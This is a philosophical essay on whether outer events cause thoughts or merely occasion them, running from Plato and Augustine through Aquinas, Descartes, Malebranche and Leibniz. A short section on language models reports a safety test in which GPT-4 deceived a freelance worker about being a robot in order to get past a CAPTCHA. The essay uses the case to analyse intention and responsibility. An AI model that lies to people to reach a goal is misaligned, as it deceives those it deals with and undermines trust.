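# Causes of thought and occasions for thought: whether a mind does more than respond

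## What separates an occasion from a cause

In philosophy, an occasion is an event that gives something else an opportunity to happen but does not produce it. Without the occasion, the other thing might not have happened when it did. Philosophers have used the word mostly about minds. When a question or a sight sets someone thinking, some philosophers (including Descartes, when he wrote about the senses) have held that the mind itself produces the thought and the outer event only gives it the opportunity. Others answer that if the thought would not have come without the event, the event was one of its causes, even if we call it an occasion. People have used the distinction to argue, among other things, that a mind acts on its own and does more than respond.

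### A knee and a door

A doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap, and the leg kicks. The tap pulls on a tendon, which stretches a sensor in the thigh muscle. The sensor sends a signal to the spinal cord and directly on to the nerve cell that drives the same muscle, and the muscle contracts. None of this needs the brain. The doctor can tap again and get the same kick, and can predict roughly what a healthy leg will do.

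Suppose a couple is driving away from their house and she asks him, "Did you lock the door?" He might say yes, or joke that he left it open for burglars. The question might remind him of the click of the key or, for no reason he could give, the front door of the house he grew up in. Or he might say nothing, because she asks every time.

A cause, in the ordinary sense, brings about its effect, as the tap brings about the kick. A condition lets a cause produce its effect. Francis Aveling, who wrote the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Condition* in 1908, gave the example of the light he wrote by. He needed it, but he was the one who produced the writing. Similarly, an intact nerve is a condition of the kick, and knowing English is a condition of the husband's reply. Aveling's example of an occasion was the king's passing by. He takes off his hat when this happens, but the king does not lift it for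 him. A stimulus is a change that a creature's senses or nerves register and to which it responds. The tap and the spoken question are both stimuli, but calling them stimuli leaves open whether either is a mere occasion.

Kreyche's *Occasion*, an entry in the New Catholic Encyclopedia, defines an occasion as whatever gives a free agent an opportunity to exercise its causality. For example, a teacher leaves a room of fourth graders and they become rowdy, or a beautiful summer day arrives and a family goes on a picnic. On this account, an occasion is not strictly necessary to what follows it, since the children might have been rowdy with the teacher in the room. Kreyche also allowed that an occasion has some influence on the agent, above all when it works as an inducement, and that it is then hard to distinguish from the end the agent is pursuing, as the fine day is part of what the family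 wants.

Not everyone draws these distinctions. John Stuart Mill, as Aveling noted, took the cause of a thing to be all its necessary conditions together, which makes the light, the nerve and the question equally parts of the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, "occasioning" is one of many words that the law uses for making a causal contribution, along with "permitting", "enabling" and "inflicting". A lawyer who calls the question an occasion therefore grants that it was a cause, which a philosopher using the same word may mean to deny.

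Three more terms concern the one who responds. Agency is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense, in which anything that affects something else acts on it, from a narrower and more usual one, in which agency means doing things intentionally. The husband who makes a joke acts in the narrow sense, but the patient whose leg kicks does not. An intention is a state that commits its holder to doing something and guides how they do it. If the husband intends to answer and a passing lorry drowns him out, he says it again. A purpose is the end for which something happens or someone does something, and it need not belong to the thing that serves it. The kick serves the doctor's purpose of testing the nerve, though the leg has no purpose of its own.

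### The strong claim and the weak claim

Someone who says that the wife's question was "only the occasion" of the reply may mean one of two incompatible things. The strong claim is that an outer occasion has no causal power over the thought that follows it. Her voice may shake the air and his eardrum, but nothing in that chain produces any part of what he thinks. The weak claim is that the outer occasion is one cause among several and does not determine which thought follows. On this view, the question helped bring about the joke but did not guarantee that there would be one.

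The strong claim has a fully developed model in occasionalism, the doctrine that God is the only genuine cause and that created things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provide at most an occasion for God to act. The strong claim about minds can be made without the theology, but it then needs a notion of cause that requires more than dependence. Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have occurred but for the event in question. The wife's question passes this test, because he would not have made that remark at that moment if she had kept quiet. A defender of the strong claim has to reply that passing the test is not enough, and can fairly point out that the light on Aveling's desk passes it too.

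The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose two hunters, each unaware of the other, shoot a third through the heart at the same instant. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so by the but-for test neither shot did. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed instead that an event contributes causally only if it is a necessary member of at least one set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each bullet belongs to such a set, and so does the tap on the knee, along with a healthy nerve and a relaxed leg. Someone who believes that the husband could have answered otherwise, with everything in and around him exactly the same, will say that no set of conditions suffices for his remark about the burglars. If so, by this criterion nothing caused that particular remark, including the question and his sense of humour. That is a serious drawback of the strong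 claim, and it shows how much the answer depends on which account of causation one uses.

A neater tool for the weak claim is a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), that causal statements have four places, though they seem to have two: this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another. Suppose Susan steals a bicycle from a shop that catches every thief. Her stealing it rather than buying it caused her arrest. Her stealing the bicycle rather than a canoe did not, since she would have been arrested either way. In the door example, his wife's asking rather than staying silent caused him to speak rather than go on driving, but it did not cause him to joke rather than say yes. Her question still affects what he says, since he would not have mentioned burglars if she had asked about the cat. It narrows his possible replies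 a good deal without determining which one he gives.

But the weak claim also holds for things without minds. Shaking a cup of dice causes them to roll rather than lie still, but it does not cause a six rather than a four, or at least no one holding the cup can make it do so. To support any conclusion about thinking, the weak claim needs an account of what, besides the question, explains the reply.

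Writers usually contrast this distinction with the stimulus-response model, which explains what a creature does by present stimuli and the links that inheritance or training has set up between stimuli and responses. On this model, the knee's kick depends on an inherited link. The husband's reply in the car depends on a great many trained ones, formed over years in which "yes" put an end to such questions and a joke got a laugh. His wife's tone, the traffic and the hour are also stimuli, and a different mixture would produce a different reply. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the term "stimulus control", which *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a preprint on creativity in artificial intelligence, traces to the behaviourist habit of looking for the source of behaviour in what an observer can see around the organism. On the stimulus-response model, the husband's reply is harder to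 predict than the kick only because more links are at work.

### Fitting a question without being its effect

A reply fits the question or fails to, whatever caused it. This relation, appropriateness, is distinct from causation, but the two are easy to confuse because they so often occur together. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi 2024) sets out the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that local stimuli elicit human speech without causing it. Anyone who holds this view cannot explain an apt reply by saying that the situation caused it, and so must treat appropriateness as a separate relation.

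Whether a response fits a question is separate from whether the question caused it, and one can see this without accepting the view. If the husband is on the phone to his brother and says "Yes, an hour ago" just as his wife asks about the door, his words fit her question even though it didn't cause them. If her voice startles him and he drops the phone, she caused him to drop it, but dropping it doesn't fit anything. The kick of the knee neither fits the tap nor fails to fit it, because a tap does not call for a reply.

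The question can also be a reason. If someone asked the husband why he said yes, "because she wanted to know" would be a good answer, but no one could give that kind of answer for the kick. Philosophers dispute whether reasons work by causing. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, a person acts for a reason when the right mental states, such as his belief that she is worried and his wish to reassure her, cause the act in the right way. On rival accounts, which most philosophers reject, giving his reason means making sense of the act by its goal, without claiming anything about what produced it. A person can recognise the question as the husband's reason before having any opinion on which theory is right, so recognising it does not settle whether the question was a cause.

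### Three questions that people run together

In arguments about occasions, people often confuse three questions. Was the outer event a cause of the thought? Did the thought come from the thinker's own powers? Did the thinker control it?

Whether a thought has an outer cause does not settle whether the thinker's own powers produced it. Even if the wife's question did not cause her husband's reply, it does not follow that he did. Leibniz and Malebranche both denied that anything in the created world really acts on a mind from outside, but Leibniz held that the mind causes its own states, while Malebranche held that God causes them and that one thought is only the occasion for the next. When there is an outer cause, the thinker's contribution can still vary. If the wife's question makes her husband remember turning the key, the question is a cause, but what he remembers was already in his mind.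 If she instead says, "You locked it, I watched you," her words cause him to believe that the door is locked, and most of what he believes has come from her.

Philosophers call it spontaneity when a mind produces thoughts or acts from its own nature or powers. This is different from freedom, because a person's own powers can produce something he has no control over. The husband's thought of the door of his childhood home came entirely from his memory, but he did not call it up. Likewise, when the doctor's hammer taps the patient's knee, the patient's own muscle supplies most of the force that lifts his leg.

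Control can begin after an outer cause has acted. The husband blurts out "Yes", hears himself, and adds, "No, wait, I only pulled it shut." Her question started him talking, and he then corrected himself. Philosophers call this readiness to correct oneself "guidance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Kieran Setiya has argued that guidance can be enough for intentional agency even when the agent did not initiate the action. Other philosophers place agency in the power to initiate, and hold that a person may begin to act spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. They have more reason than Setiya to worry about outer triggers, but even they need an argument to get from "something outside set him off" to "he was not in control", and people often take that step without one.

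### Why prompts make the question practical

A language model is a computer program that produces text from a prompt, the text or other input that someone gives it. Its output depends on that input, but people disagree about what the dependence shows. Carchidi concludes that language models are under the control of stimuli. Unless instructed otherwise, a model responds to an input with a likely continuation of it, and does not decline to answer or open a conversation itself. He grants that chance affects which words the model produces but denies that chance amounts to freedom. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) attributes the intent behind a model's words in most cases to the human operator.

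Some cases don't fit this division neatly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked a freelance worker to solve the puzzle, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then deceived him. According to the paper, the goal that humans had given the model wholly determined this apparent intention to deceive. Yet no one had asked for a lie, and the model arrived at it as a step towards the goal.

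In *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, respondents held people who caused an outcome more responsible than those who enabled it, and thought them liable to longer prison sentences and higher fines. A court may be able to avoid this distinction when a machine lies, because the law sometimes holds people responsible for a machine they own or control whether or not they contributed to what it did. But an engineer who wants to keep a model from lying again can't avoid it, since she has to decide whether to change the instructions or the model.

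## Teachers, words and perception from Plato to the Middle Ages

The husband could answer his wife's question about the door from memory. In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates questions a slave boy about geometry, which the boy has never studied. Meno, the boy's owner, has just asked how anyone can look for a thing he does not know, since he would not recognise it if he found it. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth, and that what we call learning is recollection. He offers to demonstrate this on the boy, who speaks Greek.

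### A slave doubles a square

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says they must be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy can see that it contains four copies of the first and admits that it is not double. He agrees with Socrates that the side must be between two and four feet long. The boy guesses three, works out that three times three is nine, and finds that he is wrong again. When Socrates asks once more, the boy says he does not know. Socrates tells Meno that this is progress, because now the boy will want to look for the answer.

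Socrates goes back to the large square, made up of four small ones, and draws a line from corner to corner across each of the four. These lines enclose a tilted square. Each line cuts a small square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves, while the original square contains two. The boy counts the halves and concludes that the tilted square has an area of eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates claims that he has taught the boy nothing and only asked questions.

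That is hard to accept as it stands. The boy never proposes the diagonal, and he could not have found it by guessing lengths, since the side he needs is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, which no whole number or fraction gives exactly. Socrates had to show him the line. Most of the questions call for a yes or a no and make it plain which one Socrates wants. Even the boy's wrong guess of three feet came straight after a hint that the answer lay between two and four. The questions influenced both his right and his wrong answers, so they were among the causes of those answers.

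But the boy worked out "fourfold" and "nine" himself, and used them to refute his own answers. If Socrates had told him that the diagonal gives the double square, the boy could have believed it without seeing why. A good test would have been to draw a wrong line and ask about it in the same encouraging tone. If the boy had agreed to that too, his agreement about the diagonal would show only that he was obliging. Plato doesn't include such a test, but the boy's two failures come fairly close to one, since he gave up each answer once he had counted.

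The case therefore supports the weak claim. The questions directed the boy's thinking, and his ability to count and compare explains why he accepted the result. The conversation gives little support to recollection from before birth, because anyone able to follow a simple proof could have had it. Socrates says that the boy still has only true opinions, as if in a dream, and would have to go over the same questions many times and in many ways before he had knowledge.

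### Three fingers

A sight can also help prompt thought without a questioner. In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates look for studies that will make future rulers think about what they see. Socrates holds up his little finger, ring finger and middle finger. Each looks like a finger, whatever its position, colour or thickness, so no one who sees it feels any need to ask what a finger is. But the ring finger is large next to the little finger and small next to the middle one, so we see it as both large and small. This puzzles the mind, which starts to ask what largeness is and whether large and small are one thing or two. Plato calls objects "inviting" when they give us no more vivid an idea of one quality than of its opposite. *Early learning in Plato Republic 7* notes that interpreters have mostly examined the passage for its bearing on Plato's Forms, the unchanging natures, such as largeness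 itself, that he thought the mind could grasp and the eye could not.

The slave boy met a similar conflict when the square he expected to be double turned out to be fourfold. Such a conflict troubles only someone who expects a thing not to have incompatible properties. A baby could look at the same three fingers without being puzzled. So whether a sight leads to thought depends partly on who sees it. But the fingers are still a cause, since the puzzle would not have come up if Socrates had held up only one.

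### Augustine on why words cannot teach

Augustine, the North African bishop whose writings shaped Western Christian thought, drew the more radical conclusion that words cannot teach anyone anything. He reaches it in *The Teacher*, a dialogue with his son Adeodatus from about 389, after starting from the ordinary view that we speak to teach people things or to remind them.

Augustine's main argument is a dilemma. If a man doesn't know what a word stands for, hearing it does not show him the thing. If he does know, he already has what the word was supposed to teach him. Augustine's example is *sarabarae*, a rare word from the Book of Daniel, in which a king throws three young men into a furnace and their *sarabarae* come out unharmed. Explaining that these are head coverings helps only a listener who knows what heads and coverings are, and he did not learn this from the words "head" and "covering".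 As a child he heard people make the sound "head", and eventually noticed that they made it about something he could already see. Augustine concludes that we learn what a sign means from knowing the thing, not the reverse, and that a word at most prompts us to look.

Augustine says that we use our senses to judge colours and other things we perceive, but that for things we grasp with the mind we consult a truth within us, which he identifies with Christ. Pupils check what a teacher says against this inner truth, but they credit the teacher because understanding followed so quickly on the words.

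One objection is that familiar words in a new combination can tell us about something we never saw, as the story of the furnace did for Augustine. He replies that he believes the story but does not know it, though he thinks such belief is useful. His reply depends on taking knowledge to mean seeing for oneself that something is so. A student can recite every line of a proof without seeing why the conclusion follows, and no teacher can see it for him. Augustine seems to me right about this much, if we use his standard of knowledge.

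But on his own account, words still have causal power over thought, since people form beliefs from what they hear and start looking for things because someone spoke. The argument also does not show that a mind acts by itself, since he thinks its knowledge of the highest things comes from Christ.

### Augustine on hearing

Augustine came closer to the strong claim in *On Music*, where he denied that a sound acts on the soul at all. A master and his pupil are discussing the rhythm of a spoken verse, which exists in the air, in the listener's hearing and in the memory. They have agreed that a maker ranks above what it makes. If the sound makes the rhythm in the listener's hearing, then something in the air ranks above something in the soul. The master finds this absurd, because it would make the body a craftsman and the soul his material, and a craftsman is always superior to his material.

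The master concedes that perhaps no one can explain what happens when we hear, but he offers a conjecture. The soul is always at work on the body it animates, and even in silence it keeps something like air moving inside the ear. A sound disturbs this air, and the soul then has to move it differently. The soul becomes more attentive to what it is doing, and hearing is this activity when the soul notices it. The soul feels pain when the outside thing hinders its work and pleasure when the thing agrees with its work. We feel nothing when someone cuts our hair or nails, because the air in them does not move freely enough. The body never produces anything in the soul, which is "affected by itself, not by the body". The English translator notes that the sounds are "something like occasional causes" of the rhythm in our hearing.

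According to *From Awareness to Activity*, Augustine had held a more passive view only a few years earlier, that sensation was the soul's awareness of what happened to the body. Attention is central to the later theory. Karfíková (2021), in *Attention in Augustine*, explains that attention in its most basic sense meant the soul's life-giving presence in the body, which could become concentrated on one thing.

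Augustine's soul is in much the same position as a rower who meets a current. The rower supplies all the extra effort, but he pulls harder because of the current, and would say so if asked why he was tired. The soul likewise has to change what it is doing when a sound arrives. Like any defender of the strong claim, Augustine can deny that the sound is a cause only if causing requires more than making a difference.

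### The rule that lower things cannot act on higher ones

Augustine shared his motive with the Neoplatonists, late ancient followers of Plato who ranked everything that exists from higher to lower. Tuominen's *On Activity and Passivity in Perception* describes how one of them used this ranking to revise Aristotle, who had taken the object to be the active cause of perceiving. Scholars call this commentator Pseudo-Simplicius because they doubt that the philosopher Simplicius wrote the work. He held that the object changes only the sense organ. This change stirs the rational soul, which applies concepts it already has, such as white and round, to judge what the thing is like. The change in the eye does not cause the judgement, because a lower function cannot cause a higher one.

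Tuominen points out that Aristotle also thought what happens in the sense organs does not determine reason's judgements. The two men disagreed about whether to call the judgement "perception", so their dispute is partly about a word. Anyone who counts judging as part of seeing will naturally conclude that seeing is active.

The rule is weak because it infers what a thing can do from how much it is worth. A gnat, for example, can wake an emperor. Augustine could answer that the gnat disturbs only the emperor's body and that the emperor's soul then rouses itself, but he would need a reason other than the emperor's superiority to the gnat. Descartes later gave a different reason, that ideas do not resemble the motions in the sense organs.

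### Aquinas on teachers and doctors

The Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas took up the problem of teaching in the 1250s. Question Eleven of his *Disputed Questions on Truth* opens with the objection that only God can teach. Valdivia Fuenzalida (2023) notes in *Signum scientis est quod possit docere* that Aquinas held, against Augustine, that one person can teach another what he knows.

He compared the teacher to a doctor. Some things can change only if an outside agent does the main work, as air, in medieval physics, needed a fire to turn it into fire. But a sick body often has the power to recover, and the doctor's medicines assist that power. A learner is similar, because he grasps some truths as soon as he understands them, such as that a whole is greater than its part, and can reason from these to others. He can discover these other truths alone, or he can follow a teacher who sets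 out in words the steps his own reason would take. A teacher who does not show how his conclusions follow from what the learner already grasps will give him only opinion or belief, which is close to what Augustine said about the furnace.

Aquinas returned to the subject in *Of Things Pertaining To The Action Of Man*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He considered the objection that knowledge requires an intellectual light and a likeness of the thing understood, and that no human being can cause either in someone else. He replied that the teacher moves the pupil to form the concept by the pupil's own power, without giving him the light or directly causing the likeness. The teacher is therefore a real cause of the pupil's knowledge, although the pupil does the understanding.

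Kreyche said that an occasion is not strictly necessary to what follows it. The comparison with a doctor suggests that a cause need not be necessary either. Patients often recover without a doctor, yet a doctor who cures someone does more than give him an opportunity to get well. Similarly, a teacher may help to cause a pupil's understanding of a proof even if the pupil might have worked it out alone. On this view, Socrates did teach the slave boy, although he told Meno that he was not teaching him.

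### Olivi, James of Viterbo and the choice of object

Many medieval philosophers stayed closer to Augustine. Silva, in *Augustine on Active Perception*, describes a strong tradition in which the soul was the efficient cause of perception, the cause that produces it. Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan who died in 1298, belonged to this tradition. He held that we perceive a thing by directing our attention to it. The act of attention needs the thing as its end point, but the thing does not produce the act. Olivi did not think that anything physical leaves the eye, and he criticised the old theory that we see by sending out rays. His view fits the common experience of looking straight at someone while deep in thought and failing to see him.

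All these theories have to explain why someone who looks at an apple perceives an apple and not a pear, if the apple produces nothing in the soul. Olivi answered that the thing at which attention ends shapes the attention, as a vessel shapes the light that fills it. Light takes on a round shape in a round vessel and a square shape in a square one, though neither vessel produces any light.

This is ingenious, but it gives the object a large causal role. In the four-place terms of the last section, the vessel's being round rather than square causes the light to be round rather than square. Similarly, the apple would explain why someone perceives an apple rather than a pear, and the perceiver's attention would explain why he perceives anything. That is nearly the reverse of the wife's question, which explained why her husband spoke but not what he said.

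James of Viterbo, an Augustinian friar who taught in Paris in the 1290s, thought that the soul has inborn aptitudes, which are incomplete beginnings of its later acts of perceiving and understanding. The senses rouse an aptitude, and the soul itself completes it, much as someone who hears the first notes of a familiar song can continue it.

An aptitude for perceiving apples would explain why the resulting perception is of an apple, but not why the apple roused that aptitude rather than the one for pears. If the change in the eye determines which aptitude is roused, then a bodily thing acts on the soul after all. If the soul examines the eye and picks the matching aptitude, it has already perceived the state of the eye, and that perception raises the same question. The same problem arises for Augustine's soul, which notices what happens in the ear. If neither the eye nor the soul determines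 the aptitude, something besides the soul and the body has to coordinate the two.

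## Descartes, Malebranche and Leibniz on what the senses contribute to thought

Late in 1647 an anonymous broadsheet with twenty-one theses about the human mind appeared in the Netherlands. René Descartes recognised it as the work of Henricus Regius, a professor of medicine at Utrecht who had been an enthusiastic supporter of his physics. Regius claimed that the mind needs no inborn ideas, since its faculty of thinking is enough, and that even its most general notions come from observing things or from what other people pass on. Descartes replied in *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet*, published in Amsterdam early in 1648. Like the medieval followers of Augustine, he denied that the senses put ideas into the mind, but he based this on his physics of the nerves rather than on the soul's higher rank.

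### From motions to ideas

The argument takes up about a page of Latin. Its steps are these:

1. Outer objects send nothing to the mind through the sense organs except certain motions of matter.
2. We do not conceive these motions, or the shapes that arise from them, as they occur in the sense organs.
3. So even our ideas of motion and shape are inborn.
4. Our ideas of pain, colour and sound have no likeness at all to the motions, so they must be inborn all the more.
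5. The objects have therefore not sent these ideas into the mind. They have sent something that gave the mind an occasion to form them, by its inborn faculty, "at this time rather than another".

The English version quoted in *Descartes's Secular Semantics* (1992) translates the last phrase as "at exactly that moment", which loses the contrast in the Latin. The motion explains why the idea comes now and not later.

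Descartes called an idea inborn if the mind is born with a faculty that can form it, even if the idea itself is not yet there. A newborn, for example, has no idea of red but has a faculty that can form one. He compared inborn ideas to the gout that runs in some families, whose babies do not suffer from gout in the womb but are born with a disposition to get it. The comparison suits the weak claim better than the strong one, because drinking may still cause an attack in a man who was born with the disposition.

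The argument also needs the premise, unstated in this passage, that a motion cannot cause something unlike itself. Yet a pin that bursts a balloon causes a bang, which is nothing like a pin. Descartes could answer that the bang is only more motion, this time in the air, whereas a pain is not motion at all. But De Rosa (2013), in *Descartes' Causal Principle and the Case of Body-to-Mind Causation*, challenged the common view that Descartes thought causes must resemble their effects. If she is right, the nerves may cause a pain even though it is not a copy of anything in them.

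A faculty of forming ideas doesn't explain much either. Louis de La Forge, himself a Cartesian, made fun of doctors who attributed diarrhoea to an irritated "expulsive faculty" in the intestines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Louis de La Forge*, he thought all such appeals to faculties only redescribed what needed explaining. He could have made the same complaint about a faculty that forms the idea of red whenever certain nerves move.

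Descartes had a stronger case with general notions. He asked Regius which motion could give the mind the notion that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Every motion is a particular event, but the notion holds for all things. A child may have to measure a few sticks before she thinks of it, but it also covers things she has never measured.

### The workers and the person who gives the order

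Regius had also claimed that our idea of God comes from revelation, tradition or observation. Descartes replied that one thing can come from another in two ways. Its proximate and primary cause is one without which it cannot exist. A remote and accidental cause merely gives the primary cause an occasion to produce its effect at one time rather than another. Workers, for example, are the primary cause of what they make, while those who order the work or promise them a wage are remote causes. Descartes thought that tradition and observation are often remote causes of the idea of God, because they prompt us to attend to an idea we can form. Sight by itself gives us only pictures and hearing only sounds, and our own faculty of thinking must supply whatever we take them to signify. Augustine had said much the same about the word "head".

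In the Latin text, printed in Descartes's *Oeuvres* (1905), those who give the order count as causes because "perhaps" the workers would not do the work without it. According to the definition, an occasion affects only the timing of its effect, but in the example it may also affect whether the effect happens. Descartes also plainly calls the person who gives the order a cause, so the example illustrates the weak claim.

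An order usually also determines what the worker makes, which Descartes did not mention. A customer who orders a table from a joiner gets a table rather than a chair, although the joiner does all the sawing. The senses would likewise need to affect which idea the mind forms. If a motion in the nerves affected only when an idea occurred, a pinprick might be followed by pain one day and the smell of roses the next.

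Descartes may not have meant the distinction to cover the senses, since he drew it for the idea of God. Gorham (2002), in *Descartes on the Innateness of All Ideas*, knew of no other place where Descartes used it. But Descartes wrote of an "occasion" in both passages, and used almost the same words about one time rather than another. Gorham points out that an offer of pay may or may not get the work done, whereas Descartes held that a given motion in the brain regularly comes with the same sensation. Hearing someone talk about God is more like the offer of pay, because whether it makes a person think of God depends on his mood and his past.

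### An active power in bodies

Seven years earlier, in the Sixth Meditation, Descartes had used the senses to prove that bodies exist. He argued that his passive faculty for receiving sensory ideas would be useless unless something had an active power to produce them. That power could not be in him, because the ideas came without his cooperation and often against his will. It had to be in something else, and God had given him a strong inclination to believe that it was in bodies. Since God is not a deceiver, Descartes concluded that bodies exist.

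If the mind makes its sensory ideas by its own faculty, this proof seems to fail where Descartes denies that the power is in him. Most scholars reconcile the two texts by what they call triggering or occasional causation. On this reading, the motion in the nerves triggers the mind's faculty, and the faculty supplies the idea. Bodies then have an active power, but only to trigger that faculty. *Signs Established by Nature* offers a version in which outer things bring already formed sensory ideas to the front of the mind. That is hard to reconcile with the *Comments*, where Descartes wrote that the mind forms the ideas when the occasion arises, and that what is in a faculty exists only potentially.

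In *Descartes and the Curious Case of the Origin of Sensory Ideas* (2018), De Rosa objects that triggering does not solve the problems it is meant to solve and creates new ones. She thinks its defenders have confused how we acquire an idea with what determines its content. When someone presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell rings now, but not why it plays two notes, which depends on how the bell is made. Similarly, a person could know what set off an idea of red without knowing what makes it an idea of red. De Rosa argues instead that Descartes's views on innateness, properly understood, explain why bodily states must be causes of sensory ideas.

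Triggering also seems to bring back the difficulty that led Descartes to speak of occasions. If a motion cannot cause an idea because the two are unlike, it is hard to see how the motion can cause the mind to start forming one, since that act is no more like a motion than the idea is. If the motion is instead a cue that the mind notices, the mind has to perceive what is going on in the brain, and as Gorham notes, Descartes rejected any explanation of sight that put "other eyes within our brain".

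Ortín Nadal (2024), in *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception*, argues that Descartes chose his words carefully when he wrote, in a single sentence of the *Treatise on Man*, that the nerves "cause" a movement in the brain and that this movement "gives occasion" to the soul to feel pain. The English translation she discusses uses "cause" for both. She thinks he modelled the step from brain to mind on language, which he also made his test for whether a body has a mind. The word "light" makes us think of light without resembling it, and nature could have made motions in the brain work as signs in the same way.

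One objection is that a sign works only if someone recognises it, which would bring back the eyes in the brain. Ortín Nadal answers that the philosophers Descartes studied at school also accepted "formal" signs, which help to produce knowledge without our being aware of them. But this doesn't explain how each motion came to signify its own sensation. People agree on what words mean, or learn it from others, but no one does either with the motions in his brain. Descartes answered that God set up the links and could have made the same motion signify something else.

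### Sergeant asks what an occasion is

Antoine Le Grand was perhaps the most influential of Descartes's followers in England in the later seventeenth century. He compared a nerve to a rope with a bell at its end in the brain. He wrote that motions in the brain give the soul occasion to form notions it would not otherwise form. *John Sergeant and Antoine Le Grand on the Occasional Cause of Cognition* (Adriaenssen, 2019) describes how Sergeant, a Catholic writer who defended a broadly Aristotelian theory of knowledge, asked what this occasion was if it was not a cause. Le Grand could hardly call it a cause, since he held that every effect resembles its cause and that ideas do not resemble motions.

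Sergeant first considered whether the motion of the nerves might be a motive for the soul. The soul would notice a particular motion and conclude that it should form the idea of red, for example. But the motion would give it no reason to choose red over blue. And to conclude that it should form the idea of red, the soul would already have to be thinking of red.

Le Grand had also written that the connection depends on God's will alone, as the meaning of a word depends on ours. Adriaenssen distinguishes two readings. On the first, God subjected the soul to a law, which it can follow without knowing it, as a pair of scales does. On the second, God produces the idea himself each time the motion occurs. Sergeant read Le Grand in the second way, because only then does anything cause the idea. In his reply, Le Grand still said that the soul forms its own ideas. But he also held that God keeps everything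 in existence by creating it anew at every moment, and that God causes a thing's states along with the thing. Adriaenssen concludes that Sergeant had a point, since this seems to make God the cause of every idea a soul has.

Sergeant thought the view that God directly causes everything had unacceptable consequences. It made God like an engineer who has built his machine so badly that he has to keep stepping in to run it. Created things would be "good for nothing". Fire would not heat anything, and no one could predict what it would do next without a revelation of what God was going to want. A person who moved from a premise to a conclusion would not have reasoned his way there, because God would have put him first in one state and then in the other.

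One could still defend Le Grand by saying only that certain motions are always followed by certain ideas, a law that no one can explain. That leaves something unexplained, as Sergeant said, but so did Sergeant's own theory. He held that particles from an object travel through hollow nerves to a part of the brain that is both bodily and spiritual, so that a change in it is also a change in the soul. In his copy of Sergeant's book, John Locke wrote that the reader should consider whether he now had "a perfect clear knowledg how material things get into the imateriall soule". If no one can offer more than a bare law, there is little reason not to call the motions causes, unless one insists that causes resemble their effects.

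### Malebranche leaves God as the only cause

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, had attributed all causal power to God in *The Search after Truth*, about twenty years before this dispute. He defined a true cause as one that has a necessary connection with its effect, so his argument does not depend on resemblance. If an all-powerful God wills that something happen, it would be a contradiction for it not to happen. But there is no contradiction in supposing that one ball strikes another and the second stays where it is. Only God's will meets the standard, so only God is a true cause. Adams emphasises in *Malebranche's Causal Concepts* that this argument applies to all natural causes, including one body striking another, and was not just a way to connect the brain to the mind.

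Malebranche called created things occasional causes, meaning that each "determines the Author of nature to act in such and such a way". When a thorn pricks someone, for example, God makes that person feel pain, following general laws he has laid down for the union of mind and body. Adams finds support in Malebranche's texts for two accounts of how this works. In the first, God considers each case as it arises and decides to apply his law to it. In the second, God wills only the law that whenever a thorn pricks a person, that person feels pain, and he needs to make no further decision when the prick occurs. Adams favours the second account, which gives the thorn a larger role because the prick determines what the law brings about.

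The thorn therefore passes the but-for test, since there would have been no pain without it. It also helps to explain what the person feels, because the laws link pricks to pain rather than to the smell of roses. Malebranche denied that the thorn is a cause only because he required an effect to follow necessarily from its cause.

The mind meets this requirement no better than the thorn does. A man can, without contradiction, will to raise his arm and find that it stays where it is. Malebranche added that most people don't know which nerves they would have to use to move an arm, so they can hardly be the ones who move it. In his view, even the effort to think of something is only an occasion on which God supplies the idea. In the car, the wife's voice would be an occasion for God to give her husband a sensation of sound, and his wish to make a joke would be an occasion for God to move his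 tongue. This argument doesn't help show that the husband does more than respond, because it takes away his own power to answer as well as the power of his wife's question.

Malebranche thought that God gives everyone a constant inclination towards good in general, and that a person can use his will to turn it towards particular goods or to withhold consent. It is hard to see how a person can do even this if God is the only genuine cause. Le Grand, in a similar position, admitted that God's decrees and human freedom were hard to reconcile. David Hume later argued that we never perceive a necessary connection, even between God's will and its effects, and rejected the distinction between cause and occasion.

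### Leibniz and the marble

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agreed with Malebranche that no created thing acts on another. But he thought that a thing with no power of its own would not be a substance, and that Malebranche's God would have to work a perpetual miracle. He held that each substance produces all its states from within, each arising from the one before, and he called this spontaneity. He said that a mind would have exactly the same perceptions if nothing existed except God and itself.

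Leibniz's best-known comparison is in the *New Essays*, a reply to Locke, who had compared the mind at birth to blank paper. Leibniz compared it instead to a veined block of marble. A uniform block is no more suited to the shape of Hercules than to any other shape. But if the block has veins that mark out Hercules, then Hercules is in a way inborn in it, although someone still has to uncover the veins and polish them. Leibniz held that ideas are inborn in us similarly, as inclinations or dispositions.

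The marble illustrates the weak claim well. The sculptor's blows are a cause of the statue, and the veins help to explain why it is a Hercules. But Leibniz believed something much stronger. Early in the *New Essays* he mentioned his own system, in which the senses cannot give the soul any of its thoughts, and then set it aside to speak in the ordinary way. To fit that system, the marble would have to shed its own chips without a chisel ever touching it, each at the moment a blow seemed to land.

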